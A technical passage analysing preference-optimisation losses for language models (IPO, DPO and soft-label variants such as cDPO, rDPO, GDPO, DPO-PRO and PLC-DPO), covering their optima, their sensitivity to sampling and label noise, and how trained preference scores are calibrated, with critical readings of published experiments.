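IPO's target is a fixed distance from the reference model, so which response the trained model favours depends on the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the loser by more than 1/(2τ) nats, a model with zero IPO loss still favours the loser. At τ = 0.1 this threshold is 5 nats. If every token has probability 0.5, the reference model crosses it when the winner is eight tokens longer than the loser.

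With graded labels, DPO has the same limitation at a different threshold. For a label of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.1, DPO can overturn a reference-model lead of up to 8.5 nats, and IPO one of up to 2 nats. Whether this limitation is a failure depends on what the penalty is for. A developer who trusts the reference model may want a weak preference to keep its ranking, but a lead that comes only from length is not worth preserving.

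*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, limits only the ratio of two outputs' likelihoods, not the likelihoods themselves. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a simple example with three possible outputs and a sampling distribution μ that covers only the first two. The loss fixes only the ratio between those two, so the third can have any probability below 1. IPO's guarantee against extreme policies therefore assumes that the comparisons cover everything the model might write, which no text dataset does.

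### With and without Bradley-Terry

The logit has a clear advantage when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. If judges prefer output A to B at odds of 7 to 3, and B to C at 7 to 3, the model implies that they prefer A to C at 49 to 9. The logits are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.69. The first two sum to the third, apart from rounding, so one policy can satisfy all three targets exactly and recover the reward differences.

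At τ = 1, the identity objective's target margins are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.345. No policy can satisfy all three, because the first two sum to 0.40 rather than 0.345. With uniform sampling, IPO converges to margins of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.36, which give the correct order and nearly the correct probabilities (0.68 and 0.86 instead of 0.70 and 0.84). These margins are proportional to the reward differences only because the example is symmetric. With unequal reward steps or uneven sampling, they generally are not.

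The argument for the identity is that its objective makes sense for any set of preferences. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, calls IPO free of a preference model for this reason. This is accurate for the objective but less so for the loss, which fits the linear model ½ + τh by least squares. Unusually, the fitted policy still maximises IPO's stated objective, the average win rate minus the penalty, even when no choice of h reproduces the preferences.

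DPO has no such guarantee. In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) prove that the Bradley-Terry model that DPO fits cannot reproduce some preferences, however much data is available. For example, ten outputs have 45 pairwise probabilities, but scoring each output gives only nine independent differences with which to fit them. IPO has the same limit, so it cannot reproduce such preferences either. Higuchi and Suzuki's method instead estimates the ratio between the distributions of good and bad outputs from examples labelled individually, so it does not need pairwise preferences.

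Using a separate reward model would not help, because Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and the two-stage pipeline have the same optimum whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds, as long as a best-fitting reward model exists.

### The same order at different distances

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, derive that at the DPO optimum, for any preferences, the model's predicted win rate for each output against opponents from μ equals the true win rate. Raising an output's score raises its predicted win rate, so outputs with higher true win rates must have higher scores.

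IPO also scores outputs by their average win rate. So if both methods train on the same comparisons and reach their optimum, they rank outputs in the same order by probability relative to the reference model, and differ only in how far those probabilities move from the reference.

This conflicts with a four-output example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. The fourth output beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but beats the third and the fourth only 25% of the time. They report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks the fourth output and DPO picks the first, because the 99% preference skews the result. But under uniform sampling, the fourth output has an average win rate of 0.69 and the first has 0.50, so DPO's optimum also ranks the fourth output highest. Their run may have sampled the pairs unevenly or stopped before it converged.

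Their worry does apply to the logit objective itself. If the first output beat the second 99.9% of the time, it would have the highest average logit of the four, and maximising that average would favour it, but DPO would still favour the fourth. So when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, DPO no longer maximises the logit objective, and one lopsided pair affects it less than the formula suggests. A pair with a label of exactly 1 is still dangerous if the loser never wins against anything else.

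### How sampling changes the optimum

An output's average win rate depends on which outputs it is compared with. Suppose that 55% of judges prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. A beats both alternatives, so it is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. With uniform sampling, though, B has a win rate of 0.63 and A only 0.53, because B beats C by such a wide margin. A comes first only if C makes up less than a ninth of the sampled outputs. DPO and IPO both have this dependence on the sampled outputs, even with exact labels.

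Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed μ makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for all preferences, although for any particular set of preferences some μ does. They also show that even when preferences have a consistent order from best to worst, the choice of μ can place the best output anywhere except last. IPO preserves that order for any μ if the preferences satisfy what they call strong transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. Bradley-Terry preferences have this property, and the example with C does not.

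The distances also depend on sampling. Chen and colleagues prove that the DPO optimum is the same for every μ that covers all outputs if and only if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. The IPO optimum can depend on μ even when the model holds. In the 7-to-3 example above, the IPO margin between A and B ranges from 0.145/τ, when nearly all opponents are C, to 0.20/τ, when C almost never appears, while the DPO margin is always 0.85/τ.

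Sampling better outputs more often can also make the policy more extreme. Chen and colleagues show that under IPO this widens the gaps among the best outputs when there are a few good outputs competing, all of which beat a long tail of bad ones. But in the 7-to-3 example, sampling A more often narrows the gap between B and C.

In an extreme case, the preferences form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 70% of the votes. Both methods train towards a positive margin on every step around the cycle, but the three margins must add up to zero. With uniform sampling, every output has a win rate of 0.5 and the optimum is the reference model. If A makes up 60% of the samples and B and C 20% each, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.58. Training then favours C, which beats A, even though no output in the cycle is best.

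### Repeated rounds

Developers often train in rounds, comparing outputs sampled from the current model, so that μ follows the policy. When preferences form a cycle, training then favours whichever output beats the most common one, and the favourite can keep rotating. Chen and colleagues give exact thresholds for the three-output cycle. With 70% majorities, a fixed reference model and all samples from the current model, the policy keeps oscillating around the even split if τ is below about 0.12 for IPO or 0.46 for DPO. DPO's threshold is four times higher because the logit is four times as steep as the identity at q = 0.5, so its lower stability here again comes from a difference in units.

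With strongly transitive preferences, the danger is collapse onto a single output. Some developers also update the reference model between rounds. Let α (alpha) be the weight of the current model in the new reference, with the rest on the original model. When IPO settles, its margins relative to the original model are

h = (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) / (τ(1 − α))

At α = 0.9, a penalty of 1 is as strong as a penalty of 0.1 with a fixed reference. At α = 1, the margins grow every round and the policy collapses onto the best output. IPO's bound therefore holds for one round of training, but not if the reference model keeps changing. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping some weight on a fixed reference model and mixing in outputs from other sources, although they find that a more diverse fixed source cannot by itself stop the policy from concentrating.

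Their experiments are better evidence for the mathematics than for what happens to language models. They took prompts with four rated responses from NVIDIA's HelpSteer data, picked a rating attribute at random for each pair, and converted the rating gap to a probability with the sigmoid. Filtering left 118 cyclic and 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences, on which they iterated the formulas 3,000 times. Oscillation grew with α and with the ratio of on-policy sampling to τ, as did concentration in the transitive sets. But comparing one pair on helpfulness and the next on verbosity creates cycles that a single judge might never express, so the experiment doesn't show how common cycles are in ordinary preference data.

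## Direct preference optimization with soft labels

DPO's usual loss treats every recorded winner as certain to win. Several variants instead use a graded label or an estimate of how often the labels are wrong. The simplest way to compare them is by the gradient of the loss with respect to s, because for a given pair they differ only in the gradient's sign and size and in where it reaches zero.

### Conservative DPO

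Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies the soft-label cross-entropy to DPO's implicit reward, so its gradient is p − q. Training widens the log-ratio margin h until it reaches logit(q)/β, and narrows it if other pairs have pushed it past that value.

The method began as a defence against mislabelled pairs. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit it to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's developers. The method assumes that a share ε (epsilon) of the binary labels are wrong, so it gives every recorded winner the label 1 − ε instead of 1. This is label smoothing, a general technique against overfitting.

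A label of 0.9 can come from label smoothing or from a nine-to-one vote of judges, and the loss treats the two identically. But smoothing gives every pair the same label, so at β = 0.1 the target for h is 22 nats whether the preferred answer is clearly or only barely better. Setting different targets for different pairs requires a grade for each pair.

The correct target for s can also differ between the two readings, even when the votes are the same. Suppose seven of ten recorded votes favour the first answer. If 70% of judges prefer it, s should be 0.847. If all ten prefer it and a faulty interface reversed three votes, the disagreement contains no information about preference, and the correct target is infinite. Both cases produce the same votes, so any correction for noise needs an estimate of ε from another source.

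### Robust DPO

Robust DPO (rDPO), the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, tries to undo the flips. Let L₁ be the DPO loss if the recorded winner is the true one and L₀ the loss if the other answer is. The derivation looks for a corrected loss whose average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. Writing C₁ and C₀ for the corrected losses, this requires

(1 − ε)C₁ + εC₀ = L₁ and (1 − ε)C₀ + εC₁ = L₀

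Solving for C₁ gives

C₁ = ((1 − ε)L₁ − εL₀) / (1 − 2ε)

The two coefficients add up to 1, so this loss is ordinary cross-entropy with a label above 1 for the recorded winner, (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of 10%, the winner's label is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, where cDPO would use 0.9, and the recorded loser's label is −0.125.

A label above 1 is not a probability, but it averages correctly. If the true share is 0.7 and 10% of votes flip, 66% of the recorded votes favour the first answer. The average label is 0.66 × 1.125 − 0.34 × 0.125 = 0.7. Plain DPO would settle at 0.66. cDPO moves the result further in the wrong direction, because flips already pull the average label towards 0.5 and smoothing pulls it there again:

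| True share and flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 10% flipped | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 1, 10% flipped | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 1, 40% flipped | 0.60 | 0.52 | 1 |

These are the probabilities that each method would fit to a large number of similar pairs. On a single pair with a recorded win and ε = 0.1, the gradient of the rDPO loss with respect to s is p − 1.125. Its magnitude is at least 0.125 however large s is, so training keeps increasing s and the loss falls without limit, whereas the cDPO loss reaches its minimum at s = 2.2. A model that can memorise individual pairs is therefore more vulnerable to wrong labels under rDPO than under plain DPO.

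Removing the bias also makes the loss noisier. For models whose log-likelihoods are linear in their weights, apart from normalisation, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with 1/(1 − 2ε). rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels for the same accuracy, or 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

Their main experiment used film reviews from the IMDb website:

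1. GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on the reviews, wrote four continuations of each opening, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive they were.
2. The researchers formed pairs, kept those with a clear difference in score, and used 10,000 of them for training.
3. They reversed 40% of the labels at random and trained for 1,000 steps with each loss.
4. The same classifier scored new reviews from the trained models.

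With noisy labels, plain DPO reached an average score of 0.88 and cDPO 0.83, while rDPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. When separate reward models were trained on the noisy labels and then used for reinforcement learning, the plain loss reached 0.78, the smoothed loss 0.87 and the corrected loss 0.94. Smoothing therefore helped in the two-stage pipeline, although it hurt in DPO.

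The design closely matches the assumptions of rDPO. The classifier's preferences are consistent, every error is a random flip, and the flip rate is the same for every pair. Because the true share is always 1, the test does not penalise overconfidence. It checks the mathematics well, but human disagreement rarely meets these conditions.

The second experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data, where nobody knows the flip rate. The researchers tried four values of ε for rDPO, found that 0.1 worked best, and used it for cDPO too. The figures are improvements over the starting model in the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answer to the chosen answer in the data, in percent:

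| Model and judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, judged by Llama 2 13B | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, judged by GPT-4 | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

The results improve as the label for a recorded win increases from 0.9 to 1 to 1.125. This is consistent with successful noise correction, but it would also follow if the judges preferred models that had moved further from their starting point. A run of plain DPO with a smaller β would help distinguish these explanations.

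### Geometric DPO

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses the label to scale the margin instead of setting a target. Its method, geometric DPO (GDPO), replaces the winner's likelihood by a weighted geometric average of both likelihoods,

π(y₁ | x)^q × π(y₂ | x)^(1 − q)

and the loser's by the same expression with the exponents exchanged. The reference model's likelihoods change in the same way. In the logarithm of the ratio, y₁ then has the exponent q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 and y₂ has the opposite one, so the loss becomes

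−log sigmoid((2q − 1)βh)

Strictly, the averages should be normalised to sum to 1, but the researchers treat the normalising terms as constants and drop them. A label of 1 gives ordinary DPO, while a label of 0.5 makes the loss constant, so the pair has no effect on training.

The gradient is −(2q − 1)(1 − sigmoid((2q − 1)s)), shown here for the seven-to-three vote:

| Score difference s | DPO, recorded win | cDPO, q = 0.7 | GDPO, q = 0.7 |
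|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.95 | −0.65 | −0.31 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.847 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| 6 | −0.002 | 0.30 | −0.03 |

At s = 0, where training starts, cDPO and GDPO have the same gradient for every label. cDPO stops widening the margin once the model's preference probability matches the label, while GDPO keeps widening it, so a label of 0.7 has no finite target under GDPO. Above s of about 2, GDPO's gradient for this label is even larger than DPO's for a recorded win, because it shrinks more slowly as s grows. GDPO therefore slows the growth of the margin early in training but does not limit it.

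Unlike cross-entropy, GDPO also treats separate votes differently from a single label that averages them. Ten separate votes, seven for and three against, are all binary labels, so GDPO treats them as DPO does and s settles at 0.847. But GDPO pushes s towards infinity when the same votes are recorded as one label of 0.7. Its score difference therefore cannot be converted back into a share of judges.

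The two methods also treat ties differently. If training on other pairs has given two equally good answers different scores, cDPO with a label of 0.5 moves the scores back together, while GDPO leaves them alone. The GDPO paper describes this correction as unnecessary. That seems right if 0.5 only means that the judge could not tell which answer was better, as with an AI judge that always picks the first answer. But if many people compared the answers carefully and split evenly, the label is evidence that the scores should be equal, and GDPO ignores it.

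The researchers apply the same idea to IPO. As printed, their loss multiplies the squared error by (2q − 1)² and leaves the target the same as for a recorded win. The seven-to-three vote then has the same target as a unanimous one but 16% of the weight.

### The Plasma Plan experiments

The clearest results for GDPO come from Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday goals, such as seeing a film, each with a plan written by a person. The researchers paired each human plan with one from Google's PaLM 2-L, producing about 60,000 training pairs. They also derived the soft labels from PaLM 2-L's token probabilities. DPO's binary labels record the likelier winner under those soft labels, so both methods' labels come from the same model.

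The model in training was the much smaller PaLM 2-XS. After training, it wrote plans for 861 new goals, and PaLM 2-L compared them with reference plans by GPT-4 and by PaLM 2-L itself. Two smaller versions of the dataset have fewer confident labels: "Skewed" drops all labels of 0.8 or more, and "Stairs" has progressively fewer pairs at higher confidence. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won:

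| Training data and reference | Before preference training | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma Plan, against GPT-4 | 24.5 | 66.2 | 35.7 | 72.4 |
| Skewed, against GPT-4 | 24.5 | 67.6 | 44.6 | 72.4 |
| Stairs, against GPT-4 | 24.5 | 65.9 | 46.2 | 68.9 |
| Plasma Plan, against PaLM 2-L | 47.7 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |

GDPO leads in every row, and cDPO falls far behind in the comparisons with GPT-4. GDPO's 6.2-point lead over DPO in the first row is larger than the sampling error from 861 goals, which is about 1.6 points for each win rate. But the researchers trained each model only once, so their significance tests cannot measure variation between training runs.

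cDPO's 35.7% win rate may exaggerate its weakness. A plan counts as a win if the judge gives it a probability of at least 0.5, so a small overall drop in quality can turn many narrow wins into narrow losses. When the researchers averaged the judge's probabilities instead, the scores against GPT-4 were 54.3% for DPO, 45.5% for cDPO and 55.9% for GDPO. This shrinks the gap between DPO and cDPO from about 30 points to about 9, and reduces GDPO's lead over DPO to less than 2 points.

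The poor results of cDPO also inflate the reported average benefit of geometric averaging. For Plasma Plan against GPT-4, the researchers report an average gain of 8.4 points for GDPO and two similar modifications of other methods. They measured two of the three gains against the mean of a binary baseline and a soft-label baseline. Against the binary baselines alone, the average gain is 3.2 points.

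PaLM 2-L wrote half the training answers, labelled the pairs, judged the results and helped to select the final checkpoints. The researchers compared its judgements with human ones on 861 pairs of plans by PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5. The two agreed on 81.3%, and the disagreements split almost evenly, 77 to 84, so PaLM 2-L did not noticeably favour its own plans. Using the same model to label and evaluate can still reward a method that fits the model's biases more aggressively, possibly including a bias towards length. In two published examples, DPO's plans had six and eight steps, cDPO's had three and six, and GDPO's had seven and eleven. Two examples prove little, but PaLM 2-L was instructed to look for plans that are "complete" and "informative", and the win rates are not corrected for length.

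GDPO kept its lead when the researchers added noise by flipping labels. With 10% of labels flipped, DPO won 83.0% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L's plans, cDPO 73.4% and GDPO 84.3%. With 30% flipped, the figures were 79.6%, 70.6% and 81.1%. All three fell by about three points, so GDPO was no more resistant to flips than the other two.

The same ranking appeared when Gemma 2B and 7B, two open models, were trained on Plasma Plan. With the 2B model, the win rates were 60.9% for GDPO, 57.1% for DPO and 50.5% for cDPO. With the 7B model, they were 82.6%, 79.6% and 74.3%. The effect is therefore not specific to PaLM 2-XS, though the research team and the judge were the same.

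cDPO did not always trail DPO. When the researchers trained one model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data together, cDPO beat DPO by 1.2 points on helpfulness and 2.1 on harmlessness, and GDPO beat cDPO by a little over one point on each.

### Good predictions and poor answers

cDPO was the best of the three methods at predicting preferences. On new pairs of plans by humans and PaLM 2-L, all three implicit rewards classified the winner well, and DPO was right 94.0% of the time. When the human plan was replaced by one from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, DPO's accuracy fell to 61.6% and 66.3%. cDPO had the best average accuracy, with GDPO in between.

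The researchers call this an objective mismatch. Cross-entropy rewards accurate preference predictions, but greedy decoding selects the most likely token at each step. If the reference model gives a mediocre answer a much higher probability than a better one, a policy can match the preference probabilities exactly and still produce the mediocre answer.

They illustrated this with 100 possible actions whose reward rises steadily from the first to the last. The training data cluster around actions 20 and 70. After fitting a reward model with each loss, they computed the policy as the data distribution times exp(r). With cDPO, the most likely action stayed in the low-reward cluster. DPO and GDPO moved probability to the high-reward region.

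This policy is the standard optimum from the derivation of DPO with β = 1. With a smaller β, the exponential factor would be exp(r/β), which would move the peak without changing the fitted preferences. Suppose a reference model gives a mediocre answer a probability of 0.20 and a better one 0.05, and 70% of judges prefer the better one. At β = 1, cDPO's optimum multiplies the better answer's relative odds by 7/3, which leaves the mediocre answer ahead. At β = 0.5, the factor is 5.4, and the better answer leads. The predicted preference is 0.7 in both cases. The mismatch therefore exists for a given β, but it does not imply that fitting the label is the wrong goal.

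DPO probably succeeds in the example because it overstates the rewards. If the binary labels had been randomly sampled votes, DPO would have learned nearly the same reward function as cDPO from half a million of them. Instead, the labels always mark the more likely winner, which inflates the reward differences and affects the policy in much the same way as lowering β.

The language-model experiments did not test whether a different β would help cDPO. On Plasma Plan and the Anthropic data, the researchers used β = 0.1 for DPO and cDPO, following Rafailov and colleagues, but raised it to 0.3 for GDPO because the factor 2q − 1 shrinks its gradients. They report sweeps from 0.1 to 0.5 for DPO, which did best at 0.1, and for GDPO, which did best at 0.3, but none for cDPO. With β = 0.3 for GDPO and 0.1 for cDPO, GDPO's initial gradient in h is three times that of cDPO for every label.

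A smaller β might not have improved cDPO's results. It would make the target more distant and also slow training, so the model might not reach the target in the same number of steps. At β = 0.1, the target for a label of 0.7 is already 8.5 nats. If cDPO's models wrote worse plans despite such distant targets, they may have stopped well short of them, and a higher learning rate might have helped more than a different β. A fair comparison would tune both the learning rate and β for each loss.

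On Reddit TL;DR, all three methods used β = 0.5. Against PaLM 2-L's summaries, DPO won 16.9% of comparisons, cDPO 17.2% and GDPO 19.3%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points each. GDPO still came first, but cDPO no longer trailed DPO. The datasets and labels also differ between the experiments, so the equal β may not explain the change.

Experiments by another team, reported in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), also suggest a smaller drop in performance from cDPO. They included cDPO as a baseline on binary UltraFeedback labels. Across three open models and seven sets of prompts, its answers beat those of plain DPO in 46.1% of comparisons on average. This tests label smoothing rather than per-pair grades, but it suggests that stopping at a finite target lowers the win rate by a few points, with no sign of the collapse seen against GPT-4 on Plasma Plan.

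### A penalty for overconfidence

GDPO and cDPO both take the label at face value. DPO-PRO, which Kim and colleagues propose in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, assumes instead that it may be somewhat wrong. For each pair, an imagined adversary replaces the label q by the value q′ that makes the current loss largest, subject to

(q′ − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q)

where ρ (rho) sets how far the label may move. Since cross-entropy is linear in the label, the worst value is always at one end of the permitted range. If the model favours the first answer, the adversary lowers the label by √(ρq(1 − q)), or to 0 if that would make it negative. If the model favours the second, the adversary raises it.

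The difference between the losses for a win and for a defeat is exactly s. The adversary therefore adds a penalty to the cDPO loss, which is √(ρq(1 − q)) × |s| unless the label reaches 0 or 1. The penalty grows with the model's confidence and is strongest for divided votes. Its effect on the target for s is:

| Label q | cDPO | ρ = 0.008 | ρ = 0.03 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0 |
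| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.14 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

If the permitted range includes 0.5, as it does for a label of 0.6 at ρ = 0.1, the best score difference is zero and the model learns no preference from the pair. If the label is a share of votes from M judges, setting ρ = 1/M lets the label move by one standard error. For the ten judges, this gives ρ = 0.1 and a label of 0.555. But a unanimous vote has an estimated standard error of zero, even with only three judges, so DPO-PRO offers no protection unless the developer smooths the label first.

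Kim and colleagues tested the method by training Phi-3-mini, a small open model, on UltraFeedback. They computed soft labels with a reward model and replaced each label q with (1 − α)q + α(1 − q) to simulate flipped labels. The table gives the percentage of answers that beat the preferred answer in the dataset, as judged by the same reward model and by GPT-4o mini. DrDPO is an earlier variant that guards against errors in the whole dataset, including the prompts and answers.

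| Method | Reward model, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 | GPT-4o mini, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| DrDPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

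The DPO-PRO paper states that its method beats the baselines at every noise level when the reward model judges, but both baselines score higher at α = 0.3. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, DPO-PRO leads only at α = 0.6. At that level, a label of 0.9 becomes 0.42, so the typical label favors the wrong response and a cautious method benefits from learning less. The results support DPO-PRO when labels are very noisy but give little reason to prefer it otherwise. The baselines don't include cDPO or GDPO, so it remains unclear whether the extra penalty improves on an ordinary soft label.

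In a second test, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for a programme that decides which new mothers in a health project should receive phone calls. An AI judge compared each of 9,500 pairs of functions ten times, and the share of verdicts favouring each function became the soft label. With clean labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With noisy labels (α = 0.3), DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Noise is very unlikely to have improved DPO-PRO by almost 29 points, so these win rates must vary widely for other reasons.

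### Estimating the errors during training

rDPO assumes the same flip rate for every pair, although people presumably make more mistakes on long or confusing answers. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip probability ε and minimise

−log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p))

This is the negative log-probability of the recorded label, accounting for the chance that it was flipped. Christiano and colleagues made a similar assumption in 2017 with a constant error rate. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, this loss is never larger than cDPO's for the same ε. It also responds much less to pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the recorded label. If ε = 0.1 and the model scores the recorded winner 5 below the loser, the gradient pushing s up has size 0.99 under DPO, 0.89 under cDPO and only 0.05 under this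 loss. At ε = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 training favors the recorded loser.

A small logistic regression estimates ε from the lengths of the two answers, their likelihoods and their implicit rewards. After an initial phase that relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise errors, training alternates between this regression and the language model. Xu and colleagues prove that their loss has the same optimum as training on clean labels if the flip probabilities are right, and that the regression converges quickly if the language model's preferences are right. Neither result guarantees that the regression and the language model will converge to the correct solution when they are trained together. A pair on which people disagree also looks much like a pair with frequent labelling errors, so the method may treat real disagreement as noise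 and remove it.

PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, also starts from binary labels but allows for ties. It sorts pairs by their current scores:

1. Compute s for the recorded winner against the loser, subtract the running average over recent pairs, and divide by the running standard deviation.
2. Convert the result into three weights that sum to 1. A high value favours "clean", a low value favours "flip", and a value near zero favours "tie".
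3. Average three losses with these weights: the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the answers exchanged, and log(1 + e^|s|), which pulls the two scores together.
4. Blend the result with ordinary DPO, using plain DPO at first and giving the corrected loss more influence when one of the weights clearly dominates.

The clean and flip weights together act as a soft label that the model itself generates. Because step 1 subtracts the average, a pair can count as suspicious even when the model's preference matches its label, if that preference is weaker than average. The weights are therefore poor estimates of the actual error rate. The average flip weight was 0.265 when the researchers flipped 5% of the labels and 0.470 when they flipped 30%. They state that the weights are not calibrated probabilities. Ranking pairs by flip weight is more informative. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair had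 a higher flip weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time.

With a reward model as the judge, PLC-DPO beat plain DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The next-best method had 55.5%. The paper calls that method rDPO but credits it to a source other than Chowdhury and colleagues, so it may not be their method. On clean UltraFeedback data the lead was much smaller, 60.7% against 59.6% for ROPO, which combines a noise-aware loss with filtering. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO won 56.8% of comparisons on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and ROPO won 56.5%. On 80 prompts from another set, PLC-DPO won 61.3% and ROPO won 55.0%.

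The tie component's weight rises only slightly with real disagreement. In MultiPref, it averaged 0.081 for pairs with unanimous annotators, 0.090 for pairs with divided ones and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. Removing the tie component lowered the average win rate of a small model from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip component lowered it to 51.6%, so most of the gain in that test came from reversing labels. The synthetic ties had a larger effect. When the researchers replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equal score, PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on the same data in 68.5% of comparisons.

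## Whether trained scores are calibrated

Fitting a soft label with cross-entropy gives s the right target on each training pair, but sigmoid(s) may still be wrong for new pairs. A model is calibrated if, among the pairs to which it gives a probability of about 0.7, the first answer wins about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. One vote per pair is enough to test this, because the test pools many pairs.

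### Measures of calibration

The usual picture is a reliability diagram:

1. Compute p for comparisons that the model did not train on.
2. Sort the comparisons into bins by p, often ten bins of equal width.
3. For each bin, plot the share of votes for the first answer against the average prediction.

A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident model's points lie below it where p is above 0.5 and above it where p is below 0.5. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

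ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |v_b − p_b|

Here n_b of the n comparisons fall in bin b, v_b is their share of votes for the first answer, and p_b is their average prediction.

Many preference datasets store the winner first, so the observed share of pairs won by the first response would be 1 in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, solves this by entering each pair in both orders with opposite labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) keeps one order, so its diagrams cover only half the range of probabilities.

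The Brier score and the log-loss don't require bins. The Brier score is the average of (p − v)², where v is 1 or 0 depending on the vote, and the log-loss is the average cross-entropy. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that the Brier score usually stays above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. The log-loss usually does too, because of its entropy floor.

Suppose that 70% of judges prefer the first answer in half of the test pairs and 90% prefer it in the other half. Three models all favour the first answer every time:

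| Model | Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the shares | 0.70 and 0.90 | 80% | 0 | 0.150 | 0.468 |
| Same model, scores tripled | 0.93 and 0.999 | 80% | 0.163 | 0.181 | 0.749 |
| Same prediction for every pair | 0.80 and 0.80 | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |

Tripling the scores leaves the accuracy unchanged but raises the log-loss above 0.693, the value for a coin toss. The Brier score stays below its coin-toss value of 0.25 because it limits the penalty for a confident mistake. ECE cannot distinguish the first model from the third, and a model that gives every pair 0.5 would also have an ECE of zero. ECE is therefore worth reporting only alongside accuracy and either log-loss or the Brier score.

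Chance also makes ECE positive, even for a perfectly calibrated model. With 1,000 pairs, entered in both orders and spread evenly over ten bins, such a model would have an ECE of about 0.02.

Majority verdicts are poor labels for testing calibration because they exaggerate the share of people who prefer the more popular response. If 70% of people prefer one response, the majority of ten judges will favor it about 90% of the time, so a model that correctly predicts 0.7 for such pairs has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.2 on them. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes the same problem in a task with three possible labels. When people split 62%, 25% and 13% across the labels, a correct prediction of 0.62 for the most common label counts as underconfident.

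### What a proper loss leaves open

The true probabilities minimize a proper loss only in expectation, but training uses a finite dataset. If each pair has one vote and the network can fit every vote, no finite scores minimize the loss.

Soft labels reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a network can also memorise the sampling error in a vote share calculated from three or four votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares the two kinds of label on images. With only a few annotations per image, training on individual votes, sampled one at a time, worked better than training on their average, although both methods have the same expected objective. They did equally well when the full distribution of annotations was available. Nobody seems to have repeated this test with preferences between texts.

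A misspecified model stays miscalibrated however much data it is trained on. Suppose that 70% of judges prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer A to C. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit is underconfident about the first two comparisons, predicting 64% for each, and overconfident about the third, predicting 76%.

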